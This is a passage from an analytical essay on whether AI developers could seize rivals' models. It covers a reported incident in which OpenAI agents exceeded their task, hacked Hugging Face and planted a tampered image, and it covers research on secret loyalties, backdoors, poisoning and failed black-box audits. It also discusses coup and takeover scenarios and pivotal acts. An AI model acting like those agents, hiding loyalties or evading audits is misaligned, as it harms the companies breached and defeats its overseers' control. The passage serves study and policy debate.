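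It is less clear that OpenAI had that power. The definition ignores motive, so the lack of a plan doesn't rule it out. But having the power to run or change a model means being able to use it for purposes of one's own choosing, and nobody at OpenAI could choose to use access they didn't know about. By the time the company found the stolen credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. On these facts OpenAI did not acquire anything. If its staff had learned of the access and kept it, OpenAI would have acquired the power at that moment, regardless of who first gained the access.

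Under this reading, a company could benefit from not checking what its agents do. A developer might set very persistent agents to work near a competitor's systems, avoid reading their transcripts, and benefit from whatever the agents brought back. One reply is that a company that uses the results has taken control, even if it never asked where they came from. A company that was only careless has not taken control, but it may still have to pay for the damage.

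Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the attack to the Morris worm. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program in 1988 that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter the machines but not that he meant to harm them. If OpenAI's account is right, the comparison fails on intent to enter, because Morris sent his program to other people's computers on purpose, while OpenAI was trying to contain its agents.

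A claim for negligence looks stronger, because it would depend on what OpenAI should have done after the alerts of June and July. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But a victim's forgiveness doesn't prevent the state from prosecuting.

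When a contractor set up the test, each company can blame the other. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) rejected the excuse in a letter on the Meta incident, which called "misconfigurations" with testing partners unacceptable and asked for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. The developer is the better party to hold responsible because it decides to run a dangerous model without safeguards and can check the contractor's work before the test starts.

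### From a test range to a defended laboratory

Someone who wanted to take over a competitor's deployment would have advantages that the July agents lacked. They could choose the target, study it for months and tell their agents to stay hidden from people. The agents at Hugging Face spent much of their effort on a scorer that wasn't checking their work, and some crashed their own runs in experiments.

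The agents also had advantages that most attackers lack. Very large numbers of them ran on OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI had turned off the filters that block hacking requests from customers. A criminal with an ordinary account would have to get past those filters or use a weaker model, but a competing developer can remove the safeguards from its own models.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, measures such abilities on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for practising attacks. One range simulates a company's network, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Models have improved since then. But the range had no defenders responding to the attack and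 no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute would not conclude that Mythos Preview could defeat a well-defended organisation.

Real networks can also be easier to break into than a cyber range. The July agents found working credentials on the public internet, and Claude got into real companies through weak passwords. Hugging Face did have defenders, and their AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion, but the agents moved through its clusters over a weekend before they lost access. The company has since arranged for serious alarms to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

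The agents also broke into OpenAI's own research environment. A leading developer's laboratory should be harder to enter than Hugging Face, and this break-in is the best evidence on whether it is. On 19 July the agents gained administrator control of a cluster there and reached the credentials for a service that stores secrets. Earlier they had put an altered software image into the shared store under a trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had run the image, and says that customer data and products were unaffected.

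These agents started with inside access, which an outside attacker would first have to gain. But an outsider can get similar access by phishing an employee or hacking a supplier, and the case shows what capable agents can do with it. It doesn't show that they could reach the best-guarded weights, or keep control of a deployment while the owner's security team was looking for them.

Such accidents will probably happen again. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the institute caught all five leading models it tested trying to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, in 8 to 14% of runs. In about half of its cheating runs, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a system other than the intended target. One of the three investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" that may be the last. A company that ordered an attack could also pass it off as an accident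 by blaming a faulty test, and outsiders would need the agents' instructions and transcripts to prove otherwise.

### Secret loyalties

An intruder who wants lasting influence could try to change the model's behaviour instead of keeping access to a server. One way is to give the model a *secret loyalty*, which is a hidden disposition, put there on purpose, to serve a particular person or group, called its *principal*. The model behaves normally most of the time, so its owner keeps running it. A model loyal to a competitor might recommend that competitor's products, add weaknesses to the code it writes, or do slightly worse work when its owner's researchers use it to develop the next model.

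*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) distinguishes a secret loyalty from a *backdoor*, in which a fixed signal sets off a fixed response. A backdoored model might produce nonsense whenever it reads a certain phrase. A model with a secret loyalty has to recognise many situations in which it could help its principal and choose a suitable action in each. The paper places narrow loyalties, which act only in a limited set of circumstances, in the middle of a range between the two.

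The person who plants a loyalty gains mainly one of the four powers, the power to change the model. They can give it new orders at will only if they can also send it messages, for example as a customer, and they can't stop it or keep the owner from using it. But they gain some control over every copy the owner runs, including copies on networks they could never enter themselves.

### Ways into a rival's model

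*Data* is the route open to the most people, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web and from suppliers. An outsider could plant material that teaches the model a particular habit. Lamerton and Roger cite an experiment in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with up to 13 billion parameters.

A loyalty seems to need far more training examples than a simple backdoor. In the paper's own experiment, a simple backdoor took hold after fewer than 1,000 examples. The models learned the narrow loyalty much more slowly, and the main training set had about 60,000 conversations, including examples of when not to act. An outsider would find it hard to get so much consistent material past a developer's filters, especially in the later stages of training, where datasets are smaller and more carefully chosen.

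*Software* is a more direct route. Developers build their training systems partly from other people's programs, and a compromised program could alter the data or the finished weights without anyone deciding to accept bad material. The image that OpenAI's agents planted was aimed at a test, but the same research environment also ran training jobs. *Staff* may be the most effective route, since someone who works on post-training already has permission to change how a model behaves and knows which checks it will face. The shared approval that protects weights from theft would also make this harder.

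OpenAI's experience also suggests that training can give a model unwanted behaviour without anybody noticing. It trained the research model during the weeks when agents had an unauthorised message board, and agents running that model later built a new one. OpenAI didn't intend this, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the training caused it. Still, a developer that failed for two months to recognise the importance of an accidental change could also overlook a deliberate one.

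The planted behaviour also has to survive the owner's later training. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which backdoors survived safety training. Safety training on examples designed to provoke the bad behaviour could teach the model to hide the backdoor better instead of removing it.

### What audits can find

To test whether an audit would catch a secret loyalty, Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The altered models encouraged users to commit extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only if the user already held certain extreme views. With such users, all three models did so in about 70% of test conversations. They did so in at most 2.5% of conversations with users who didn't hold those views, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

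The auditors had *black-box* access, meaning they could talk to a model but could not examine its weights or training data. They used five methods, including asking the model directly and writing the start of an answer for it to complete. They worked with several levels of prior knowledge, from a general suspicion that the model might have a hidden aim to a full description of the loyalty.

Auditors who didn't know the principal gave 3,150 answers across the three models and four variants, without one confirmed detection. A third of those answers came from auditors who knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. When auditors knew the politician's name, the best method exposed the loyalty in 17% of attempts on one model, and most methods still found little or nothing.

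An automated auditor, a program that holds long conversations with the model under test, did no better without the name. When it had a full description, the behaviour appeared in 40 to 50% of its conversations with the three main altered models. But the smallest unaltered model also gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations. An auditor who pushes a model hard enough towards a suspected loyalty may cause the behaviour that is then taken as evidence.

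Checking the training data worked better. The experimenters had another AI model rate random samples for anything worrying, and it identified poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though false alarms increased as the share fell. The poisoned examples encouraged political violence, which is easy to recognise. Advice that slightly favours one company over another would look much more like ordinary data. Inspecting the data also can't reveal a change made directly to the weights.

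Access to a model's internals may also help. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The objective did not involve loyalty to anyone, and the teams knew there was something to find, but the result suggests that a developer can audit its own model much better than a customer can.

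Nobody has publicly shown that an outsider put a secret loyalty into a leading developer's model. The experiments used small open-weight models, and the experimenters had full control of the training. An attacker would have to gain that control, which is a strong reason to doubt that such an attack would be easy. The absence of known cases is weaker evidence that it would be difficult, because a successful secret loyalty would stay hidden, and the audits customers can perform would probably miss it.

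The success rate stayed at about 70% from the smallest model to the largest, so size alone didn't protect the models within that range. A developer could test whether its checks would protect a much larger one. It could ask a few trusted employees to plant a harmless loyalty in a model it doesn't intend to release, tell nobody else on the staff, and see whether the usual reviews of data, code and behaviour find it.

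## Whether a leading developer could take over its rivals

A developer can normally hope to defend its models about as well as other companies can attack them, but not if one competitor's AI becomes far better than everyone else's. Such a competitor could find software flaws that nobody else could, outbid others for chips, and advise a government that had come to depend on it. In the extreme case, it would have a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that it could dominate all rivals, including states.

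Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one. A side with a decisive advantage would almost certainly win a conflict but might suffer badly, for instance if some of the enemy's nuclear weapons still worked. With an overwhelming advantage, it would win with negligible losses. A company that could defeat its rivals only by wrecking its own business would have good reason not to try.

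How large a lead a developer would need to take over its rivals depends mostly on whether the government supports the takeover. Police, courts and armed forces protect the rivals, so a developer acting against the government's wishes would have to be able to defy a state. With the government's help, it would need a much smaller lead.

### The five premises

The argument that a leading developer could take over its rivals has five premises:

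1. Automated research gives one developer a large lead over all the others.
2. That lead gives it the power to break into its rivals, buy them out or win over the state.
3. Rivals and governments can't respond in time.
4. The people who head the leading developer want to take over.
5. Its staff, its board and its AI systems go along with them.

Most of the material for this argument comes from two works about seizing a country rather than a company. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three dangers from AI that surpasses the best human experts. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. They could plant secret loyalties in systems that other people use. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI that excels at hacking, strategy and weapons design. Exclusive access matters most for a takeover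 of rivals, because a leading developer could use its AI against them even if they never use its models.

Forethought expects fewer companies to be able to afford the best models, and fewer people within those companies to control them. A government might also merge the leading projects for security. A developer with a large enough lead could then extend it by buying more chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them.

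The other work, by the group behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, is a fictional scenario in which the chief executive of a company called OpenBrain becomes the effective ruler of the world. One step is eliminating rival American developers. The group's members put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI systems don't take over themselves. Those guesses don't measure the chance that a company takes over its rivals, which it could do without ruling anything else.

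### How a short lead could become a long one

People and AI systems now share the work of AI research. If AI systems did all of it, a developer could add researchers by starting more copies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of a first-rate AI researcher, each working 100 times faster than a person. They point out that even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

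A simple calculation shows how such a speedup would affect a lead. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another. Their positions can be measured in months of ordinary progress from the point at which a developer can fully automate its research. The leader reaches that point first and begins to progress ten times faster. The rival continues at the ordinary speed, gets there three months later, and then speeds up by the same factor.

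| Months since the leader automated its research | Leader's position | Rival's position | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The gap grows from 3 months of ordinary progress to 30 and then stops growing. The calendar lead never changes, because the rival always reaches the leader's position three months later. The gap in progress is the calendar lead multiplied by the speed of research, so it widens further only if the speed keeps rising. If the leader moved at 20 times the ordinary speed in its second three months, it would reach 90 months of progress while its rival was at 30, a gap of 60.

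Thirty months is a long time in AI development. Thirty months before December 2026, OpenAI had not yet released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. A company defending itself with the models of that time would struggle against agents like those that broke into Hugging Face. But the leader has only three months before its rival has the tools the leader first attacked with. The leader would have better tools by then, though a defender may not need equally good tools to keep an attacker out.

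This calculation probably overstates the gap, because ordinary progress comes partly from having more chips, and automated researchers can't immediately speed up chip deliveries. Suppose half of ordinary progress comes from more chips and half from better methods. If methods improve ten times faster, each calendar month brings half a month of progress from chips and five months from methods. The leader then moves 5.5 times faster, and after three months it is 16.5 months ahead instead of 30. The lead would be smaller still if experiments couldn't keep pace with the researchers' ideas, or if each improvement were harder to find than the last.

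The rival's behaviour matters as much. It may not have to repeat the leader's research, since it can hire the leader's staff or learn the leader's methods or steal the leader's weights. A rival that stole the weights after three months would gain 30 months of progress at once. But a rival with fewer chips might never reach the leader's speed, and one that didn't know how the leader had automated its research might take much longer than three months to automate its own.

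### The leads and speeds of 2026

Public rankings show no sign of a lasting leader. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the median stay at the top lasts about seven weeks and that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used index of model ability, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The length of a stay at the top doesn't show how large the lead is, because a developer just behind can jump well ahead with its next release. But leaders have usually lost first place within two months, so they have had little time to use it.

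These rankings cover only released models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October and was using its strongest models internally. Other developers also have unreleased models, so outsiders can't tell who is ahead when those are counted, or by how much.

More is known about how far AI has sped up research. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 6 September, that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 18 November it published new figures in a second report with the same main title (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development (Campbell,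 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

| Measure at OpenAI | Earlier | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks of 2–4 hours that agents complete alone | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Research tasks of 4–8 hours that agents complete alone | 13% (March) | 35% |
| The median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | About $1,500 (September) | $2,400 |

The averages combine tasks with very different success rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run, but in only 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that serve its models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate. It also reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6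 Astra, but that some described working out ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

These figures measure how much AI contributes to the work, not how fast the models improve. On Epoch's index, which combines many tests into one score, OpenAI calculates that the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If the two figures are comparable, progress has sped up by about 17%, while each researcher's agents now work 11 times as long as they did in May.

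Anthropic's case looks stronger. The company let METR researchers work inside it for eleven weeks. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speedup, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

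At that speed, a three-month lead equals 5.7 months of progress at the earlier pace, far short of 30 months. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times, which would make the lead equal to 3.9 or 9 months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives several reasons for METR's doubts. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. The estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

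It's also unclear whether Anthropic is pulling away from its competitors. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies'. Comparing OpenAI's 17% with Anthropic's doubling proves little, because the companies used different versions of the index and different starting periods.

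Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, judging themselves about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for the chips to finish an experiment.

The public can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. If he is right, part of Anthropic's advantage is a secret that a departing employee could take with them, and rivals could speed up soon after learning it.

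The trend is more worrying than the current speed. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi considers the measured speed-up several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. He adds that a naive extrapolation would put full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop their own successors without people, less than a year away. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The evidence so far shows some acceleration, though not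 a tenfold speed-up.

### Turning a lead into control

A leading developer could start to take control of its rivals' systems by breaking into them. The July agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than a day, so even a lead of a few weeks could be enough. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. OpenAI offers that model only to approved security customers. A developer that kept such a model entirely to itself could exploit the flaws it found instead of reporting them.

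However, a model that finds flaws can also help repair them. The AI Futures Project considered a storyline in which OpenBrain, its fictional leading developer, uses its AI to hack rivals' models and make them loyal to OpenBrain's chief executive. It left this out of its story, partly because computer security may come to favour the defender as AI improves. A break-in also gives control only until the owner expels the intruder, and the leader would have to prevent that at several companies at once.

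Buying rivals is slower, since a merger review alone can easily outlast a three-month lead. Even unlimited money wouldn't get around the control rights that protect OpenAI and Anthropic. The leader could instead buy up chips. In one variant from the AI Futures Project, better AI brings more revenue, which pays for a larger share of new chips, which produces better AI. Buying up chips could ruin a rival, which might then agree to sell, but it wouldn't by itself give the leader any power over the rival's models. It would also fall outside the definition of unilateral acquisition, because a company has no right to chips that somebody else has bought.

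Such a plan would also be slowed by long contracts under which rivals have already reserved much of the computing power that will become available in the next few years. The leader may also be renting machines from a rival, which could shut them off if it believed the leader was about to attack it. The leader would therefore need its own data centres, or hosts that didn't know what it was doing.

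In the scenarios, the leading developer relies on the state instead. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain has a lead of three to six months in early 2028. Its AI and the committee that supervises the company persuade the government to combine all American computing power in one project, supposedly to stay ahead of China. The president uses the Defense Production Act to effectively close rival projects and give their computing power to OpenBrain. Officials present this as an equal partnership. The rivals' chief executives demand that their own AI systems check OpenBrain's model for hidden loyalties, but by then the model is capable enough to hide them from the tests.

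The group took this step from *AI 2027*. In that scenario's Slowdown Ending, where the AI systems stay under human control, the government partly nationalises AI development and transfers the rivals' computing power to OpenBrain in the same way. OpenBrain's chief executive gets only one seat on the committee in charge. In the later story, he gains real control by planting secret loyalties in the company's models before the government steps in.

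The transfer takes the rivals' chips rather than their weights. It lets the project stop its rivals' models in their former data centres, and the government, which issued the order, holds that power. The law on such an order is unsettled, and the rivals would sue. The leader gains control only if it also controls the government's project. Without the secret loyalties, the story ends with a powerful state and a company working for it.

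The events of 2026 also give a leading developer little reason to count on the government's favour. Having one of the best models didn't protect Anthropic from the Pentagon, which could turn to other suppliers. A much larger lead would remove those alternatives, but officials who fear depending on one company have a strong reason to keep its rivals in business.

### Whether anyone could respond in time

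A fast leader would first have to go unnoticed. Forethought observes that companies don't have to disclose how capable their internal models are, and that a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests. OpenAI publishes its reports voluntarily, although it argues that the law should require developers to publish signs of recursive self-improvement. METR needed eleven weeks to assess one company that had invited it in. In the example with a three-month lead, a similar investigation would finish about two weeks before the rival reached the leader's starting point.

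Copying would also be harder if the leader kept its best model inside the company, because rivals can distil a model only if they can get answers from it. The leader would give up revenue by not selling the model, unless it could earn more by using the model itself.

Other countries might act before rival companies could. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any foreign project that seems close to a *strategic monopoly*, their term for dominance so complete that even nuclear weapons no longer protect a rival. They call this standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with spying, then use hackers or blackmailed insiders to secretly spoil training. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the building.

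*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that sabotaging an AI project is easier than defending one. Training runs often go wrong on their own, so a developer may mistake an attack for bad luck. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground, and an underground one takes three to five times as long to build. The paper concludes that states already deter one another with the threat of sabotage, even without a treaty. It also criticises the idea of an American project that would use the Defense Production Act to gather chips in a desert compound, because satellites would see it and China wouldn't wait for it to succeed. OpenBrain's combined project in *AI 2027* would be a similar target.

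This kind of deterrence protects states and only incidentally protects companies. A government that damages a leading foreign developer's data centres does so for its own safety, and it may not care whether an American company has taken over its domestic rivals. It would care if the takeover put most of the United States' chips under one company's control. A rival company that sabotaged the leading developer would be committing a serious crime.

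Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, restates the theory with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The article collects objections from researchers at several institutes, together with replies, and assigns a probability to each of three claims:

- *China would expect to lose nearly all its power* if the United States alone had AI that surpasses people in every strategically important field (70%). Against this, even such an AI might not be able to disable every nuclear weapon, and dozens of surviving warheads would still deter an attacker.
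- *China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage* (60%). It might hold back for fear of war, or because it expected to catch up by copying. The danger also has no clear threshold, so an American project could grow in steps too small to provoke an attack. Delaney replies that uncertainty about where the threshold lies can deter as well.
- *The United States would back down* rather than risk a world war (60%). It might instead think China was bluffing, or spread its training over many protected sites.

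Multiplied together, these probabilities give deterrence about a 25% chance of working, although the figures are one person's judgement and, as Delaney notes, the claims affect one another. Not all the objections help a company that wants to take over its rivals. If nuclear weapons still deter even the best AI, that company can't dominate states either, and its own government could stop it.

Policies that would support deterrence conflict with protecting model weights. Delaney suggests that anyone who favours mutual sabotage should not want developers to pursue the highest security level, so that other countries can see what they are building and disrupt it with cyberattacks. Weaker security would also let those countries steal the model. Sabotage and theft would both end the leader's monopoly, but theft would leave two states with a dangerous system instead of none.

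The leader's own government is closer and has more ways to act. If officials knew about an internal model, they could restrict it as abruptly as they restricted two of Anthropic's released models in June, and they could order the host to disconnect it. They wouldn't need an AI as good as the leader's, because cutting a building's power doesn't require matching the abilities of the software running there. This holds only while the model runs in known buildings and officials aren't relying on it for advice.

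### What the leader would want

A developer 30 months ahead would have little use for its rivals' models, since its own would be far better. It might want their chips or their best researchers, but most of all it might want to stop their models. OpenBrain's chief executive acts against rival systems because they compete with his for influence and might expose what he has done.

Some evidence suggests that the industry's founders have long worried about such ambitions in each other. Court documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI include an email in which Ilya Sutskever warned Musk against a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". The same email refers to a fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, might create an AI dictatorship. Fears like these show how a person could attempt a takeover without thinking of himself as a tyrant, because he expects someone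 worse to do it first, though they don't show that any of these men wanted to rule. Concern for safety could lead to a takeover attempt in the same way.

Public statements in 2026 suggest that a takeover is less likely. In September, Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business supported him. A leading developer that planned to dominate the field might make the same call, hoping that its rivals would comply. But bringing in outside evaluators, as Anthropic did with METR, makes a secret plan harder to carry out.

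A developer with ordinary ambitions may also be able to achieve them without a takeover. If its product is by far the best, it can win customers lawfully and charge high prices, and attacking rivals would put that at risk. Forethought argues that many leaders who would never set out to seize power might do so if an easy chance appeared, so removing such chances could prevent most attempts even if a determined person could still get around the safeguards.

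A cautious chief executive would also have reason to hesitate because he couldn't verify that an AI seizing power for him was loyal. From outside, a loyal AI looks the same as one that is using him and will later turn on him. The AI Futures Project assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they intend but that nobody can reliably check which goals it has, and it admits that these assumptions are in tension.

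### Who would have to go along

A takeover today would need many willing people. Engineers would have to direct the attack, security staff would have to ignore it, and lawyers and directors would have to approve any necessary purchases or keep quiet. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit in 2023 after the board dismissed Sam Altman. A plan to break into competitors' systems would give staff a stronger reason to leave, and any one of them could report it.

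Automation would make employees' consent less important. Forethought worries that AI systems could replace most of the researchers who now need access to the best models, leaving a few executives in charge. Those executives might also demand models without safeguards or monitoring, arguing that restrictions waste their time. OpenBrain's chief executive has such a model, and it plans the whole operation for him. He still needs some human help, so he uses the pretext of a secret inquiry into spies to persuade a few compliant employees to give him access to databases and switch off some monitoring.

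That scenario depends on AI doing most of the research, and OpenAI's November report still describes people as central to it. OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so the company couldn't continue without its researchers, and staff can refuse to cooperate as long as they are needed. A developer that no longer needed its staff would probably lead by more than a few weeks, because the automation that replaced them would also speed up its research.

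The AI systems might refuse as well. Claude has turned down tasks from government users, and Forethought wants developers to train their models not to help anyone plant secret loyalties or evade the company's security, and not to help executives escape the board's control. This training would have to apply to internal models too, because the chief executive wouldn't be bound by restrictions that apply only to customers.

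In the July attack, OpenAI's agents knowingly went beyond their task though no person had ordered them to, which is a reason not to rely on AI systems to refuse. A chief executive might find such systems easy to use for a takeover but hard to stop.

A board could dismiss the chief executive if it found out about the plan. But boards meet occasionally and learn about the company mostly from its managers, so a plan lasting a few weeks might be over before the directors discussed it. Boards would do better to require several people's approval before anyone can use an unmonitored model or disable the logs. The AI Futures Project thinks a government that took the problem seriously could prevent a takeover by insiders, and that this would be considerably easier than making sure AI systems have the right goals.

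### Which premises fail most easily

The claim that nobody could respond in time is the easiest to refute, because one exception is enough. A cloud host could disconnect the leader, or a government could order it to stop. A rival could keep a clean copy of its weights offline and wait. To prevent all of these responses, the leader would need something close to a decisive strategic advantage, and a temporary lead in software doesn't provide one while others control the data centers, the electricity and the armed forces.

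It is almost as doubtful that a leading developer could turn its lead into lasting control of its rivals. Break-ins are fast but easy to reverse. Buying a rival is slow, and voting rules can block the purchase no matter how much the leader offers. The leader might well damage its rivals or leave them without chips, but controlling their models for years would be much harder, and it would have little reason to try.

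The evidence from 2026 contradicts the claim of a large lead, but this is the conclusion most likely to change. First place still passes from company to company, and the best independent estimate of acceleration is about twofold rather than tenfold. Hardly anyone expected even that a year earlier. The same trend will weaken the objection that staff would refuse, because that objection depends on the company still needing them.

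Only one of the few people who head leading developers would need to be ambitious enough to attempt a takeover, and outsiders can't rule that out. Relying on their character would be unwise, because they don't yet have the opportunity.

The five premises also tend to be true or false together, so multiplying their separate probabilities understates the chance that all five hold. Research that became ten times faster, for example, would widen the lead, make break-ins easier, leave others less time to respond and reduce the need for staff. If each premise had an even chance of being true, multiplying would give about 3%, which would be correct only if the premises were independent.

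A takeover with the government's help avoids several of these weaknesses. The leading developer needs less of a lead because it doesn't have to defy the state, and the government can order rivals to hand over what an intruder would have to steal. Officials only have to believe that national security requires a single project, and some already do. But the government would then hold the power over the rivals' systems, and it might take over the leading developer next.

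## Whether such a takeover could be justified on safety grounds

A chief executive might seize or disable a rival's system because he believed it was about to cause a catastrophe. Suppose engineers at one company learn that a competitor will switch on a system tomorrow that could escape its owner's control and kill a great many people. They warn the competitor and the government, but neither acts. The engineers could get into the competitor's data centre and shut the system down. Most people think it's right to break down a stranger's door to put out a fire, and a company's claim to its servers seems no stronger than the stranger's claim to the door.

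The safety case for a takeover depends on three claims: the rival is about to cause a catastrophe, the state won't stop it, and the intruder will be more careful than the rival.

### Pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave this idea its best-known form. He calls an action a *pivotal act* if it will make a large positive difference a billion years from now. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he argues that someone has to perform one, because even if a careful developer builds a safe AI, less careful developers will soon be able to build an unsafe one, and a single failure could kill everyone. He concludes that the careful developer has to use its AI to stop all the others while it is still ahead. His usual example is burning every GPU, the type of chip that most AI models run on. He uses it only to indicate how powerful the AI would have to be, and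 doesn't recommend doing it.

A pivotal act goes much further than seizing one rival's model, because it must also stop the next careless developer. Stealing a rival's weights wouldn't stop the rival from running the original. Someone acting purely for safety would need the ability to stop every copy of the model, but not to run one.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, had criticised such plans earlier that year in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He argues that they do harm before anyone carries them out. Other developers and governments will distrust a company that plans to shut them down by force, and may prepare to resist it. Inside the company, staff have to worry about which colleague will decide it is time to act.

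Critch also argues that even if the world would be safer with certain projects shut down, it doesn't follow that one company should shut them down alone. An AI capable of destroying the world's chips could presumably also help demonstrate the danger so that governments could act. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, likewise thinks safe AI can lower the risk through many ordinary contributions, none of them pivotal.

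Defenders of pivotal acts reply that governments ignore even clear demonstrations. They point out that a pandemic did not lead governments to ban the riskiest virus research. But in a 2023 essay for Time, Yudkowsky himself asked governments to ban large training runs worldwide and to enforce the ban, if necessary, by bombing data centres that broke it.

### Testing the three claims

One safety argument for a takeover is that the rival is about to cause a catastrophe, but the rival itself would hold most of the evidence for this. OpenAI admits that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A company that doesn't know how careful its rivals are would struggle to know that one of them is about to cause a disaster. Published safety reports help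 only a little. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's own reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Even states at war have misjudged a rival's progress. The United States set out to build an atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg that showed the German effort was far behind. The Americans carried on, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project because of the finding.

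Rare dangers also produce many false alarms. Suppose that one in every 100 alarming reports about a rival describes a real impending catastrophe, and that a developer recognises 90% of the real ones but mistakes 5% of the others for real. Of 10,000 reports, it would correctly act on 90 and wrongly act on 495, so it would be right only about 15% of the times it acted. A 15% chance of a catastrophe that would kill millions is certainly enough to call the police, but it justifies a break-in only if the break-in is likely to work and nothing less drastic would.

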